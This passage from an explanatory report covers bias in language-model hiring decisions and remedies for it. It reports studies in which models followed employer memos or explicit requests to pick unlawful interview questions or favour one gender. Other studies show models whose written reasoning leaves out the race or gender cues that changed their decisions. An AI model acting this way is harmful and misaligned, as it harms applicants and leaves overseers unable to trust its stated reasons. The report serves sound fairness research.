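| Emotionally unstable person | 44.6% | 25.2% |
| Eleanor Roosevelt | 94.5% | under 1% |
| Margaret Sanger | 95.1% | 47.7% |

The women's share rose to 95.4% with a description of someone very open to new experiences, and to 99.1% with Mary Wollstonecraft, the eighteenth-century advocate of women's rights. The task makes such enormous changes easy to produce, because when only a title separates two candidates, a slight change in preference can decide almost every case. With real résumés, differences in qualifications would decide many of the choices.

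The figures' known views explain only part of the change. The women's share rose for 95 of the 99 figures, and it is unlikely that all 95 would have been keener to hire women than an ordinary recruiter today. Asking the model to imagine a famous person's choice may itself have raised the share. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi could have checked this by also asking about someone with no known views, such as an invented person with an ordinary biography.

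Roles also changed how often the model refused to choose. When given the role of a disagreeable person, Llama-3.1 often refused, saying that choosing by gender would be discriminatory, but it chose men 89% of the time when it did answer. In the role of an emotionally unstable person, it cited anxiety as the reason for refusing. It refused in 98.8% of cases as Adolf Hitler and 57.4% as Joseph Stalin. A role can therefore make a model both more likely to refuse and more one-sided when it answers.

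When given no role, Llama-3.1 chose women for jobs with about 9% lower advertised pay than the jobs it chose men for, even after the researchers adjusted the cutoff so that women received half of its callbacks. Eight of the ten personality descriptions widened this gap.

Roles can also affect answers to more general questions. In *Fairness Testing of Large Language Models in Role-Playing*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave ten models 33,000 questions designed to provoke biased answers, each with an assigned role. Removing the role reduced biased answers by an average of 23.8%. For example, GPT-4o-mini declined to say whether Asian or European architects produce more functional designs, but chose the Asian architects when told to answer as an architect. The researchers had asked GPT-4o for roles likely to discriminate, so ordinary job titles probably have a smaller average effect.

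The profile of an actual recruiter may have much less influence. For *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions*, Abril, Rangel and Zanoni (2025) hired 277 recruiters in Ecuador, who each chose between two applicants for each of ten vacancies. Except in some control pairs, the two applicants were broadly similar but differed in gender, Venezuelan origin or sexual orientation. GPT-4o-mini then chose between the same pairs, with and without instructions to imitate the individual recruiters.

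The researchers scored the recruiters' and models' choices by how closely they matched a typical model's. Without a profile, GPT-4o-mini was 1.77 standard deviations from the average recruiter. When it was given a recruiter's background and order of decisions, the distance was 1.53. When it also saw only the parts of the application that the recruiter had opened, the distance fell to 0.80. Restricting the information brought the model much closer to the recruiters than describing their backgrounds did.

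This scale measures the similarity of choices, not group preferences, so the experiment does not show whether the profiles also transferred the recruiters' biases. Random choices came closest to human choices, at a distance of 0.30. The model may have differed from the recruiters partly because it was more consistent.

### Pressure from the employer

In *HireWatch*, Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026) studied pressure from within a company by having 18 models prepare job interviews. Each model had to select 25 questions from a list of 200. Fifty questions on the list were unlawful under US federal rules or guidance, such as those about pregnancy, religion or past illnesses. The other 150 were lawful, so a model never needed to choose an unlawful one. A random selection would be 25% unlawful on average.

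When the prompt gave only the job title, duties and working conditions, unlawful questions made up at most 6.6% of any model's selection. The researchers then added one of four memos to the prompt:

| Memo | What it told the model |
|---|---|
| Hiring manager | Look beyond the résumé at candidates' home situation and health |
| Senior operations | Assess the whole candidate, despite the guidelines |
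| Company policy | Assess candidates in areas that an internal standard makes mandatory |
| Insurance | The insurer requires candidates without pre-existing conditions |

All four memos increased the share of unlawful questions, and the last two had the largest effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro selected no unlawful questions when given only the job and its duties, but 63.4% of its questions, or about 16 out of 25, were unlawful under the policy memo. Under the insurance memo, the share was 41.7% for GPT-4o-mini, 28.6% for GPT-4.1-mini, 2.9% for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.6% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's share amounts to about one unlawful question in every seven interviews.

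Nghiem and colleagues suggest that the models respond more strongly to organisational rules than to a manager's personal request. But the memos also differ in how specific they are. The insurance memo is close to an order that the employer reject people with health problems, while the senior operations memo is little more than a request for a broad assessment. A fairer test would put the same request in each sender's name.

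Human recruiters also selected more unlawful questions under pressure, but not as many as the worst models. In a group of 41 human resources professionals who saw only the job and its duties, 1.20% of the selected questions were unlawful. In a group of 36 who also saw the policy memo, 11.63% were unlawful. Nine of the 18 models exceeded that percentage under the same memo, and six exceeded 20%.

When a memo put models under pressure, reminding them of the law greatly reduced their unlawful questions. A short paragraph naming the relevant laws lowered the median model's share of unlawful questions by 10.59 percentage points under the policy memo and by 7.53 under the insurance memo. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it lowered the average across all four memos from 36.9% to 1.2%. Adding the text of the laws made little further difference, which suggests that the models already knew the law but did not apply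 it. Among professionals who saw both the policy memo and the reminder, the share was 1.89%. Without a memo, the shares were already low, so the reminder could not reduce them much.

HireWatch measures which questions a model selects, not whom it would hire. The experiment has no applicants, so it can't measure selection rates or callback gaps. A model might ask everyone about childcare and ignore the answers, or ask only lawful questions and still prefer one group. The results show how far pressure can push a model towards collecting information that employers could use to discriminate.

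The "unlawful" labels are also not entirely clear-cut, as the lawyers who checked the list agreed with 86.7% of them. Some of the most frequently selected questions sound practical, such as "Do you need reasonable accommodation to perform this job?" Refusals count as zero unlawful questions, so a model that refuses to help gets the same score as one that selects only lawful questions.

### Outright demands

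The Indian job adverts provide the closest comparison between a neutral prompt and an explicit request for one gender. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found 3,065 adverts in which employers appeared to ask for men and 3,338 in which they appeared to ask for women, together about 2% of the total. Llama-3.1 chose the man in 87.0% of the adverts for men and the woman in 90.2% of those for women.

To compare the six models, they used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

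κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Llama-3.1 followed 88.7% of the requests overall. If its choices had been unrelated to the requests, about 50.1% would still have matched. Its kappa is therefore (0.887 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501), or about 0.77. The other models' kappas ranged from 0.55 for Granite to 0.92 for Ministral. Ministral followed requests for women even though it otherwise almost always chose the man, at least in the original order of names.

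The adverts with a request were not a random sample, which weakens the comparison. Employers asked for men more often in fields such as construction, where Llama-3.1 tended to choose men anyway. But occupation cannot explain most of the effect, because women's share of Llama-3.1's callbacks ranged from about 31% to 50% across the main occupational groups, while it was 13% for adverts asking for men and 90% for adverts asking for women. The researchers identified requests by searching for the words "male" and "female", so they may have counted some adverts that mentioned sex for another reason. Such errors would make the requests appear to have less effect on the models' choices than they did.

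How closely a model followed instructions also depended on its assigned role. Every personality description reduced Llama-3.1's kappa, from 0.77 to between 0.09 and 0.61. Kappa was lowest when the role was a person very open to new experiences; in that role, the model chose women almost regardless of the advert. An employer who assigns a role could therefore unintentionally make the model follow another part of the same prompt less closely.

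No published hiring experiment appears to have randomly added an order to prefer or reject a group and compared the results with those from a neutral prompt on the same applications. In the tests with Indian adverts, small models from 2024 usually complied with requests for a particular gender. Those tests do not show how current models respond to an order to reject applicants by race, age or disability, including how often they refuse.

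An experiment to compare uninstructed and instructed bias would submit the same matched applications under several randomly assigned prompts. One prompt would be neutral, one would contain an irrelevant passage of similar length, and the others would contain a hint, a memo or a direct order to favour one group. Each instruction would need a version favouring each group, because a model might obey an order to prefer women but refuse one to prefer men. Each instruction's effect would be the change it caused in the callback gap between groups.

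The researchers would have to record refusals separately from rejections. A model that refuses to judge any application creates no callback gap but is useless to the employer. If a model refuses more often for one group, it is treating the groups unequally. The researchers would also need to measure how large a callback gap can arise by chance.

The experiment would need most of its applications to detect the smaller effects. With 24,024 pairs for each prompt, the number Gao and colleagues used for race, it could reliably detect a change of about 0.6 points. A few hundred pairs would be enough to detect a 50-point gap caused by an instruction.

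### Size, direction and consistency

The sizes of instructed and uninstructed bias can be compared directly only when the task is the same. When Llama-3.1 chose between Mr. X and Ms. X for adverts with no explicit gender request, it chose men more often by 18 percentage points. With an explicit request for a man, it chose men more often by 74 points, and with one for a woman, it chose women more often by 80. Some roles affected the choices as much as these requests did. The 18-point gap comes from a forced choice, so it is not comparable with the smaller gaps from yes/no screening.

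A small bias in every decision can still affect more people than a large bias in a few. In the Indian data, requests for a man or a woman changed Llama-3.1's choice in fewer than one in a hundred adverts, assuming it would otherwise have chosen women 41% of the time. Its general preference for men also affected the other 98% of adverts, which made no such request. Without this preference, women would have received about nine more callbacks per hundred adverts. Instructed bias would have a larger total effect if many employers gave such instructions, but nobody knows how many do.

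The direction of instructed bias depends on the instruction, so it can differ between employers who use the same model, whereas uninstructed bias is more likely to favour the same groups for all of them. Wang and colleagues found that models tended to favour women and Black candidates and disadvantage disabled candidates. But the direction of uninstructed bias also depends on the task. Llama-3.1-8B slightly favoured women in the audit by Gao and colleagues, which used full profiles, while a version of the same size favoured men in the Indian experiment.

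Models differ more in their response to pressure than in their neutral behaviour. In HireWatch, the models were within about seven percentage points of each other before the memos and more than 60 points apart under the policy memo. A model's result without pressure was also a poor guide to its result under pressure, with a correlation of 0.36 that was not statistically significant. With only 18 models, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.7. An employer who tests a model with a neutral prompt learns little about how it will react to a new company policy.

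The OpenAI results suggest that newer models can be much more resistant to pressure. Larger models were not always more resistant, since Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 selected fewer unlawful questions than the larger Sonnet 4.6. None of these experiments included the current flagship models, so their response to such memos is unknown.

### Do a model's stated reasons reveal the bias?

An employer may not be able to detect bias by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Karvonen examined more than 1,000 responses from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 in the hiring experiment with company details. The interview rates showed race and gender bias, but the stated reasoning showed no sign of it.

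This evidence is weaker than the 1,000 decisions suggest, because most of them would have been the same under another name. If the name decided 50 of them, finding no disclosure in those 50 would still be consistent with a disclosure rate of up to about 6%. Even so, a recruiter who read the explanations would almost never have found the bias.

A model may leave bias out of its written reasoning without trying to hide it. Karvonen points out that a résumé decision is simple enough for a model to make without written reasoning, so the text may only justify a decision already made. This would be less likely in a task that requires many written steps.

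In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used language models to suggest factors that might influence hiring, edited 1,336 applications to add or remove each factor, and asked seven models whether to interview the candidate. They called a bias unverbalized if the factor had a significant effect but the reasoning mentioned it in no more than 30% of the pairs of applications in which the decision changed.

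All seven models showed unverbalized effects of gender or race, ranging from 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points and always in favour of women or Black applicants. The method also detected that QwQ-32B invited applicants with better Spanish 4.0 percentage points more often, which an ordinary name experiment would have missed.

In a similar test with loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debts as a decisive problem in one version and as acceptable in the other. Each explanation seems reasonable on its own, so a reader would notice the inconsistency only by comparing the two.

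The 30% limit can misclassify some biases because decisions also change at random. Suppose 9% of pairs get different answers, 6% in favour of the woman and 3% in favour of the man. The gap is three points, so gender accounts for about a third of the changed decisions. A model that mentioned gender every time it mattered would mention it in about 33% of these pairs, barely above the limit. Models may therefore partly disclose some of the biases that Arcuschin and colleagues call unverbalized.

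In many other combinations of model and factor, the model mentioned the factor in its reasoning often enough to exceed the limit. The researchers counted a statement that gender was "not a factor" as a mention, so these mentions are not necessarily admissions. Their table describes these factors as significant, but their procedure drops them before the significance test. It is therefore unclear how many real biases the models disclosed.

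Evidence from outside hiring also suggests that a model's reasoning doesn't reliably show whether its answers are biased. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* compared the bias in five models' reasoning with the bias in their answers, across 11 kinds of bias. The correlation was below 0.6 in most cases, so bias in the reasoning usually accounted for less than 36% of the variation in the answers' bias.

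Models do not reliably disclose the influence of instructions either. Karvonen describes experiments in which researchers add a hint to a question, such as a professor's opinion about the answer, and check whether a model that changes its answer mentions the hint. Models often mention it only 20% to 40% of the time. In the hiring experiment, models never mentioned race or gender, but the tasks are too different for a close comparison. HireWatch has no data on disclosure because its models returned only the numbers of the questions they selected.

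When a model is instructed to discriminate, an investigator can find the discriminatory memo or order in the prompts, if the employer kept them, even when the model never mentions it. A neutral prompt contains no such evidence, so the investigator has to resubmit applications with different identity cues or compare selection rates across many applicants.

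## What reduces uninstructed bias?

An employer that finds a gap between groups under a neutral prompt can add an instruction to be fair, change how the model processes applications, or hide the details that identify an applicant's group. Researchers have tested all three, mostly on models from 2025 or earlier, but have seldom checked whether the model still picks good candidates.

### Telling the model to be fair

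A fairness instruction leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, including the applicant's name, so the model has to discount the name's influence.

In an early test in 2023, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic varied people's demographic details in what Morla and colleagues describe as 70 high-stakes scenarios. Telling the model that race, gender and age must not influence the decision greatly reduced the differences in its decisions between groups. Veldanda and colleagues reported a similar result that year with real résumés and swapped names.

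Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still work when the prompt looks more like an employer's. Theirs is the full paper on the hiring experiment with company details. They took up to 120 real résumés from IT workers and gave each one names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt contained one of four instructions:

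- a reminder that discrimination by sex, race or pregnancy is illegal;
- a warning from Tamkin and colleagues, which rules out favouring disadvantaged groups as well as discriminating against them;
- a request to check for hidden assumptions and unnecessary job requirements;
- a long statement that fairness means neutrality in both directions.

The bare version of the prompt contained little besides the résumé. The realistic version added that Meta was hiring for mid-level IT roles in three West Coast cities, and included a long description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table shows the gaps in interview rates for three commercial models, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions.

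| Model | Race, bare | Race, Meta | Gender, bare | Gender, Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Black 1.1 | Black 8.9 | Women 1.1 | Women 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Black 0.5 | Black 8.4 | Women 0.7 | Women 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | Black 1.1 | Black 6.6 | Women 3.8 | Women 6.1 |

Four open models showed the same pattern. Mistral Small 24B had the largest average gap. In the Meta version, it selected Black candidates for interviews about 12 percentage points more often than White candidates, up from 2 points in the bare version. With the request to check for hidden assumptions, the gap was almost 15 points.

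Karvonen and Marks conclude that fairness instructions work in simple tests and fail in realistic ones. Their results show that a model can have a large gap despite such an instruction, but not how much the instructions helped, because the published tables include no prompts without a fairness instruction. Without any instruction, the gap in the Meta version might have been 20 points, or it might have been the same. Not every gap in the bare version was close to zero either, since GPT-4o favoured women by 3.8 points.

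Some of the increase may also come from the models advancing fewer candidates. In the bare version, the four open models advanced between 86% and 95% of candidates on average, which left little room for a gap. In the Meta version, the two with the largest racial gaps advanced only 40% and 54%, while the two with smaller gaps still advanced about 80%. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4 advanced about 82% of candidates in the Meta version when told to check for hidden assumptions, and still favoured Black candidates by 7.5 points.

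Asking the models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer reduced the racial gap in the Meta version to 0.2 points in Gemini and 3.8 in GPT-4o. Karvonen and Marks then added to the prompt that the job had more than 200 applicants and that only about the top 10% should get an interview. The racial gaps rose to 7.2 points in Gemini and 4.6 in GPT-4o, again in favour of Black candidates, and both models favoured women by 7.8 points.

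GPT-4o advanced few candidates under this prompt, so even a moderate gap between groups could break the four-fifths rule. When asked to check for hidden assumptions, it advanced 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3% of White candidates, an impact ratio of 0.5 for White candidates.

No one appears to have repeated this comparison on models from 2026. In the closest later experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues found gaps in favour of women and Black candidates on the same résumés in models including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They varied the candidates' characteristics but not the fairness instructions, so their results show only that gaps persist on these résumés.

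Gao and colleagues found no clear racial or gender gap in GPT-5.4-mini, but their prompt had no careers-page text and no limit on interviews. Those additions produced large gaps in the 2025 models, so an employer can't assume a newer model will stay neutral when a prompt includes them.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Telling the models to uphold company values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly did not consistently reduce differences between men, women and non-binary candidates in hiring, ratings or pay. With one of the study's prompts meant to reduce bias, a version of Llama 2 hired women up to three times as often as men.

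Their measure of success is poor, though. They scored bias as one minus the p-value of a test for a difference, so the score depends on sample size as well as the size of the gap. With large samples, a remedy could halve the gap and leave the score almost unchanged.

Appeals to fairness also had limited effects in the hiring game, where a bonus for diversity worked much better. By contrast, a reminder of the law sharply reduced unlawful questions in interview preparation. This may be because a model can recognise an unlawful question and leave it out, but may be unable to detect when a name has tipped a close decision.

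### Asking the model for reasons

There is only weak evidence that a model judges more carefully when it has to explain itself. In the Meta experiment, reasoning reduced the racial gap, but not once the prompt told the model to be selective.

*Small Changes, Big Impact*, a study from March 2026, tested whether explaining a verdict reduces bias in 18 models that judged résumés without names. Each model either gave only its verdict or first wrote two or three sentences explaining it. When the models explained first, the average gap between the most and least favoured groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points in head-to-head comparisons. In a separate scoring task, a similar measure rose from 6.3 to 7.2 points.

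Explanations reduced bias in some models and increased it in others, so the slightly worse averages do not show that explanations generally increase bias. In the head-to-head comparisons, the gap shrank in nine models and grew in the other nine. In the scoring task, it shrank in eight and grew in ten. An employer would have to test its own model to find out whether explanations help.

Asking models for reasons can also make them stricter with everyone, although it is meant to affect only the difference between groups. In the experiment by Gerszberg and colleagues, it made models 15% to 40% less likely to hire a candidate, depending on the prompt and on how the résumé signalled gender.

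### Editing what the model represents

Karvonen and Marks also tried affine concept editing, which doesn't depend on the model following an instruction and requires no further training. A model's internal activations contain information about the applicant's race and gender. If that information lies along a particular direction, a program can neutralise it while the model reads the application.

1. The researchers feed the model short decision scenarios from the dataset by Tamkin and colleagues, in versions that signal different groups. At each layer, they average the activations for each group.
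2. They subtract one group's average from the other's. They divide each number in the result by its usual variation, so that naturally large numbers do not dominate, and scale the whole to a length of one. The result is a direction, *u*, that represents race or gender.
3. They measure how far along this direction each group's average lies and take the midpoint, *b*.
4. When the model reads a real application, they move every activation, *v*, to that midpoint:

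*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

Suppose activations for White names average 1 along the race direction and those for Black names average 3, so the midpoint is 2. The edit moves each applicant's activation to 2 along that direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. It subtracts 0.7 from an activation at 2.7, for example, and adds 0.8 to one at 1.2. The researchers do this for race and gender at every layer and for every piece of text.

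They chose the midpoint because setting the value to zero damaged some models. Gemma-3 could no longer produce valid answers, perhaps because zero was far from the values it normally uses.

The table shows the gaps in the Meta version before and after the edit, averaged over the four fairness instructions, which stayed in the prompt. The last column shows the percentage-point change in the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

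| Model | Race, before | Race, after | Gender, before | Gender, after | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | Black 11.6 | White 0.6 | Women 6.8 | Women 2.4 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | Black 10.3 | Black 0.2 | Women 2.6 | Women 0.7 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | Black 3.8 | Black 0.5 | Women 2.0 | Women 1.1 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | Black 2.1 | White 0.5 | Women 0.3 | Men 0.5 | −0.5 |

The edit also worked when the prompt described General Motors and asked for only the top 10% of candidates. The average racial gaps, which had ranged from 2.5 to 5.7 points, fell to 0.6 points or less. This is good evidence that the method generalises, because the researchers found the directions in short invented scenarios and applied them to real résumés. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, which Karvonen and Marks cite, reduced bias by about half and worked poorly when the prompt changed.

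The averages make the edit look somewhat more reliable than it was, because gaps in opposite directions cancel across the four instructions. After the edit, women's lead in Gemma-3 12B grew from 3.6 to 5.4 points under the hidden-assumptions instruction, while under the long neutrality statement the model favoured men by 3.2 points.

The edit also changed the overall interview rate, lowering it in Mistral and raising it in Gemma-3 12B. Mistral had selected about 46% of Black candidates and 34% of White candidates for interview. Afterwards it selected about 33% of each, so the gap closed almost entirely because fewer Black candidates got interviews. Gemma-3 12B had selected about 59% of Black candidates and 48% of White candidates, and afterwards it selected 67% of both, which is higher than either group's earlier rate.

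Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but equalising rates of 59% and 48% doesn't explain why both rose to 67%. The edit seems to have changed Gemma-3 12B's overall threshold for granting an interview as well as its treatment of race. In the bare version of the prompt, where there was little bias to correct, the edit changed interview rates by less than two points.

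An employer also needs access to a model's internal computations to edit them. Karvonen and Marks could edit only the four open models. A company that uses Claude, Gemini or GPT through an ordinary online service can't make this edit, so it has to rely on prompts, changes to the applications or human review of the decisions. Developers could build the edit into their services, but they would need a separate direction for each characteristic. The experiment covered only race (Black and White candidates) and gender (men and women), not age or disability.

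### Removing names

Deleting the applicant's name from a résumé guarantees that the name can't affect the model's answer. This works with any model and removes no qualifications. But a résumé contains many other clues to a person's background, and a model may respond to those instead.

Karvonen and Marks tested one indirect clue to race by removing the names and adding a line about membership of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly White (Georgetown or Emory). In the Meta version, all four open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, by 2.4 to 7.6 points on average.

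Colleges differ in more than their students' race, so a model could have reacted to prestige instead. The edit provides some evidence against this. The researchers had found the race and gender directions without using any college names, and when they neutralised those directions, the largest remaining average gap was 2.1 points, in favour of candidates from the predominantly White colleges.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* tested a wider range of clues in Singapore. The researchers collected 100 real job descriptions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one résumé for each, with a minor weakness so that scores could rise as well as fall. They then added a section on languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies that hinted at the candidate's ethnicity and gender. This section had five versions for each of eight groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian men and women. For example, it might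 list silat, a martial art, for a Malay man or baking for a Chinese woman.

The tested models could easily tell the groups apart. Their F1 scores, where 1 means every guess is right, were 0.93 to 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.91 to 0.98 for gender. When only the languages were left, Gemini 3 Flash still identified ethnicity almost perfectly but could no longer identify gender, which depended on the activities, volunteering and hobbies.

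The paper concludes that languages are the main clue to ethnicity. But the researchers always removed languages last, so they never tested résumés that kept the other clues without the languages. Mentions of volunteering at a mosque or playing in an Indian orchestra would probably still reveal many applicants' ethnicity.

The models also tended to rank résumés that suggested Chinese or Caucasian applicants highest and those that suggested Malay or Indian applicants lowest. When the models scored each résumé alone, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups, the opposite of the usual result in tests with names. The models agreed fairly well on the order of the groups, so the differences are unlikely to be random. But every model saw the same five résumé versions per group, and they may all have responded to particular hobbies in them.

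Some of those hobbies could be relevant to the job. A robotics club, for example, might indicate technical interest. The results by occupation suggest that relevance affects how the models rank men and women. Résumés implying that the applicant was a Chinese man came first in 15 of the 18 models for gender-neutral jobs, but in only four for jobs that mostly employ women. Relevance is a weaker explanation for the ethnic ranking, which was much the same in all types of job.

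The researchers ran a smaller test to separate the effect of ethnicity from that of hobbies. In it, the résumés for each job differed only in the languages listed. All four models in the test preferred the version that suggested a Chinese applicant. The gap between the most and least favoured languages ranged from 0.8 percentage points in Mistral Small 3.2 to 13.3 in GPT-5-mini. The researchers excluded jobs that required a particular language, but an employer in Singapore may still find Mandarin useful. The preference could therefore be partly a judgement about skills, although it would still favour some ethnic groups over others.

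Even the way an applicant writes can be a clue to their background. Hofmann and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard American English, although the texts did not mention race. There is little later evidence on dialect in hiring, but in the closest study, by Rao and colleagues in 2025, models rated transcripts of Indian job interviews below British ones. *Small Changes, Big Impact* describes that study's disparities as linked to linguistic features, not to explicit signs of the candidates' background.

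An employer could have another program rewrite every answer in standard English, but this might also remove evidence of how well a person communicates. Tonneau and colleagues found that dialect can affect a model's answers even when the model does not infer race from it, so asking a model to guess the applicant's race would not be a reliable check on the rewritten text.

Removing names can also cause a problem if an employer does it inconsistently. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) compared résumés with and without names on eight AI platforms. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored an underqualified candidate 8 to 24 points lower out of 100 when the résumé had a name from any of the six groups tested than when it was marked "Name Redacted". If only some applications in a pool had names, this difference could outweigh any gap between groups.

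### Does equal treatment preserve good selection?

A model that gives everyone the same score treats all groups equally but is useless for choosing among applicants. A remedy could reduce a gap between groups just by making the model score all applicants more alike, and this would look like a success in an audit that only swaps names.

Webster looked for this problem in 13 versions of models that were free to use in mid-2025. The audit used three fictitious résumés, written for a senior job in finance, a senior job in fraud prevention and a job as a human resources manager. Three experienced recruiters agreed on which candidate best suited the job their résumé was written for, and which suited theirs least. Webster first varied the names, then removed them and submitted each résumé for all three jobs.

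Grok 3 looked almost perfectly fair. Adding names from any group did not change its average scores for the finance and human resources candidates, and lowered its scores for the third candidate, a call-centre manager who had applied for the fraud post, by less than five points. But it barely distinguished between suitable and unsuitable candidates. For the human resources job, it gave 92 points to the human resources candidate, 92 to the call-centre manager and 89 to the finance manager. GPT-4o gave them 83, 61 and 24.

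Webster then invented two service workers with no relevant experience and submitted their résumés for the finance job. One résumé was well written, and the other was full of financial terms in absurd contexts, such as overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok 3 gave the well-written résumé a score of 15 and the other a 92. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave both low scores.

Webster calls Grok's apparent fairness an "illusion of neutrality". The description is reasonable, but Grok did show some ability to judge candidates. It gave a low score to the well-written but irrelevant résumé, and like the other models it responded to differences in quality when each of the three main candidates applied for the intended job. The audit can reveal a serious weakness, but it used too few résumés to measure how well a model would choose from an ordinary pool of applicants.

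The experiments on remedies include no comparable check. Karvonen and Marks measured the side effects of their edit with MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and with interview rates. Neither measure shows whether the edited model chose better or worse candidates. This matters most for Gemma-3 12B, which lost 3.7 points on MMLU and selected many more people for interviews after the edit. The additional candidates might have been strong applicants the original model had wrongly rejected, or weak ones the edited model could no longer identify as weak.

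The wording of a fairness instruction can also affect how strictly a model screens candidates. With the bare version of the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 advanced about 79% of candidates after the reminder of the law and 92% after the request to check for hidden assumptions. GPT-4o did the opposite with the selective prompt, advancing 28% after the reminder and 9% after the request. The results don't show which level of strictness was better.

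A more informative test would apply each remedy to résumés that recruiters had already ranked, with versions of each résumé for different groups. It would also include clearly unsuited candidates. Researchers could then check whether the gap shrank and whether the model still ranked the candidates in roughly the right order.

Names and contact details reveal almost nothing about ability, so removing only those should be least likely to make selection worse. Removing languages, colleges and activities as well would hide more about an applicant's background, but it would also hide skills and achievements that some employers have good reason to value.

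## Do these differences reach real applicants, and who is liable?

Hiring software has selected real applicants at different rates by race, but the largest study covered software that scored people's performance in online games, not language models. The evidence on language models and real applicants is more limited, and some of it comes from a company that sells a rival product. In the United States, applicants can sue over such differences without proving that anyone intended them. In the most closely watched case, against the software company Workday, a judge has let most of the claims go forward, but no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated.

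### Four million applications to one vendor

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of the vendor pymetrics from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover about 3.4 million people, who sent 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

Applicants played 12 or 16 short games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. It gave the models no names or résumés. Applications that scored above 0.5 got the label "recommend". The rest, about 42%, got "do not recommend", which usually meant rejection.

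The researchers checked each position separately and corrected for the number of positions they tested.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
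| Extra recommendations if those positions had treated the group like the most-selected one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The extra recommendations would have gone to about 7% of all applications from Black applicants and 4% of those from Asian applicants.

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published only pooled results, in which a gap favoring one group in some jobs can cancel out a gap favoring another group in other jobs. For example, the software might recommend 40% of Black applicants and 60% of White applicants for one job, and 70% and 60% for another. If the two jobs attract equal numbers of Black applicants and equal numbers of White applicants, the pooled rates are 55% and 60%. The pooled impact ratio is then 0.92, although the ratio for the first job is 0.67. Even grouping the pymetrics positions by occupation hid almost all of the adverse impact. The ratios for Black and Asian applicants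 fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering.

The study probably missed some affected positions. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups it examined, and it left out positions where fewer than 30 people from a group had reported their race. On the other hand, it had no independent measure of how well applicants suited the jobs. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law.

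Stanford HAI's summary, written by the same researchers, makes somewhat stronger claims than the paper. It applies the 26% figure to Black applicants, but the figure is a share of applications. It also says the tools "increase racial bias", which the study cannot show because nobody knows whom these employers would have chosen without the software.

Some applicants were also rejected for every position they applied to. Among those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with the roughly 3% expected if each application had failed independently 42% of the time. Among those who applied to ten, 4% got none. When the researchers ran the same test on the field experiment by Kline and colleagues, where employers did not share one vendor, applicants were rejected everywhere no more often than independent decisions would produce.

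Applying more widely would have helped applicants. The researchers had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But in a simulation where people applied to jobs related to their real choices, they needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

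These results show that software can produce adverse impact without access to applicants' names, even when its maker tries to remove group differences beforehand, as pymetrics did. They do not measure how large the differences would be in a language model that reads résumés.

### Language models and real candidates

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* compares nine language models from 2024 and 2025 with Match Score, a product of the hiring software company Eightfold. Four Eightfold employees ran the test on about 10,000 pairs of a real candidate and a job. A program first removed names, locations and contact details, and the prompt told the models not to judge candidates by race, gender or other protected attributes.

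The impact ratio, which is the selection rate of the least selected racial group divided by that of the most selected, ranged from 0.64 for o3-mini to 0.81 for DeepSeek R1. It was 0.96 for Match Score. Match Score also better distinguished candidates who later got an interview, offer or job from those who did not. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the language models scored 0.74 to 0.77.

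The table shows the percentage of candidates in five of the seven racial groups whom each system selected.

| Group | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick | Match Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 76.6 | 66.2 | 64.3 |
| Hispanic | 71.7 | 46.7 | 66.9 |
| White | 68.5 | 56.9 | 66.4 |
| Black | 65.9 | 53.7 | 66.3 |
| Native American | 59.3 | 46.2 | 66.9 |

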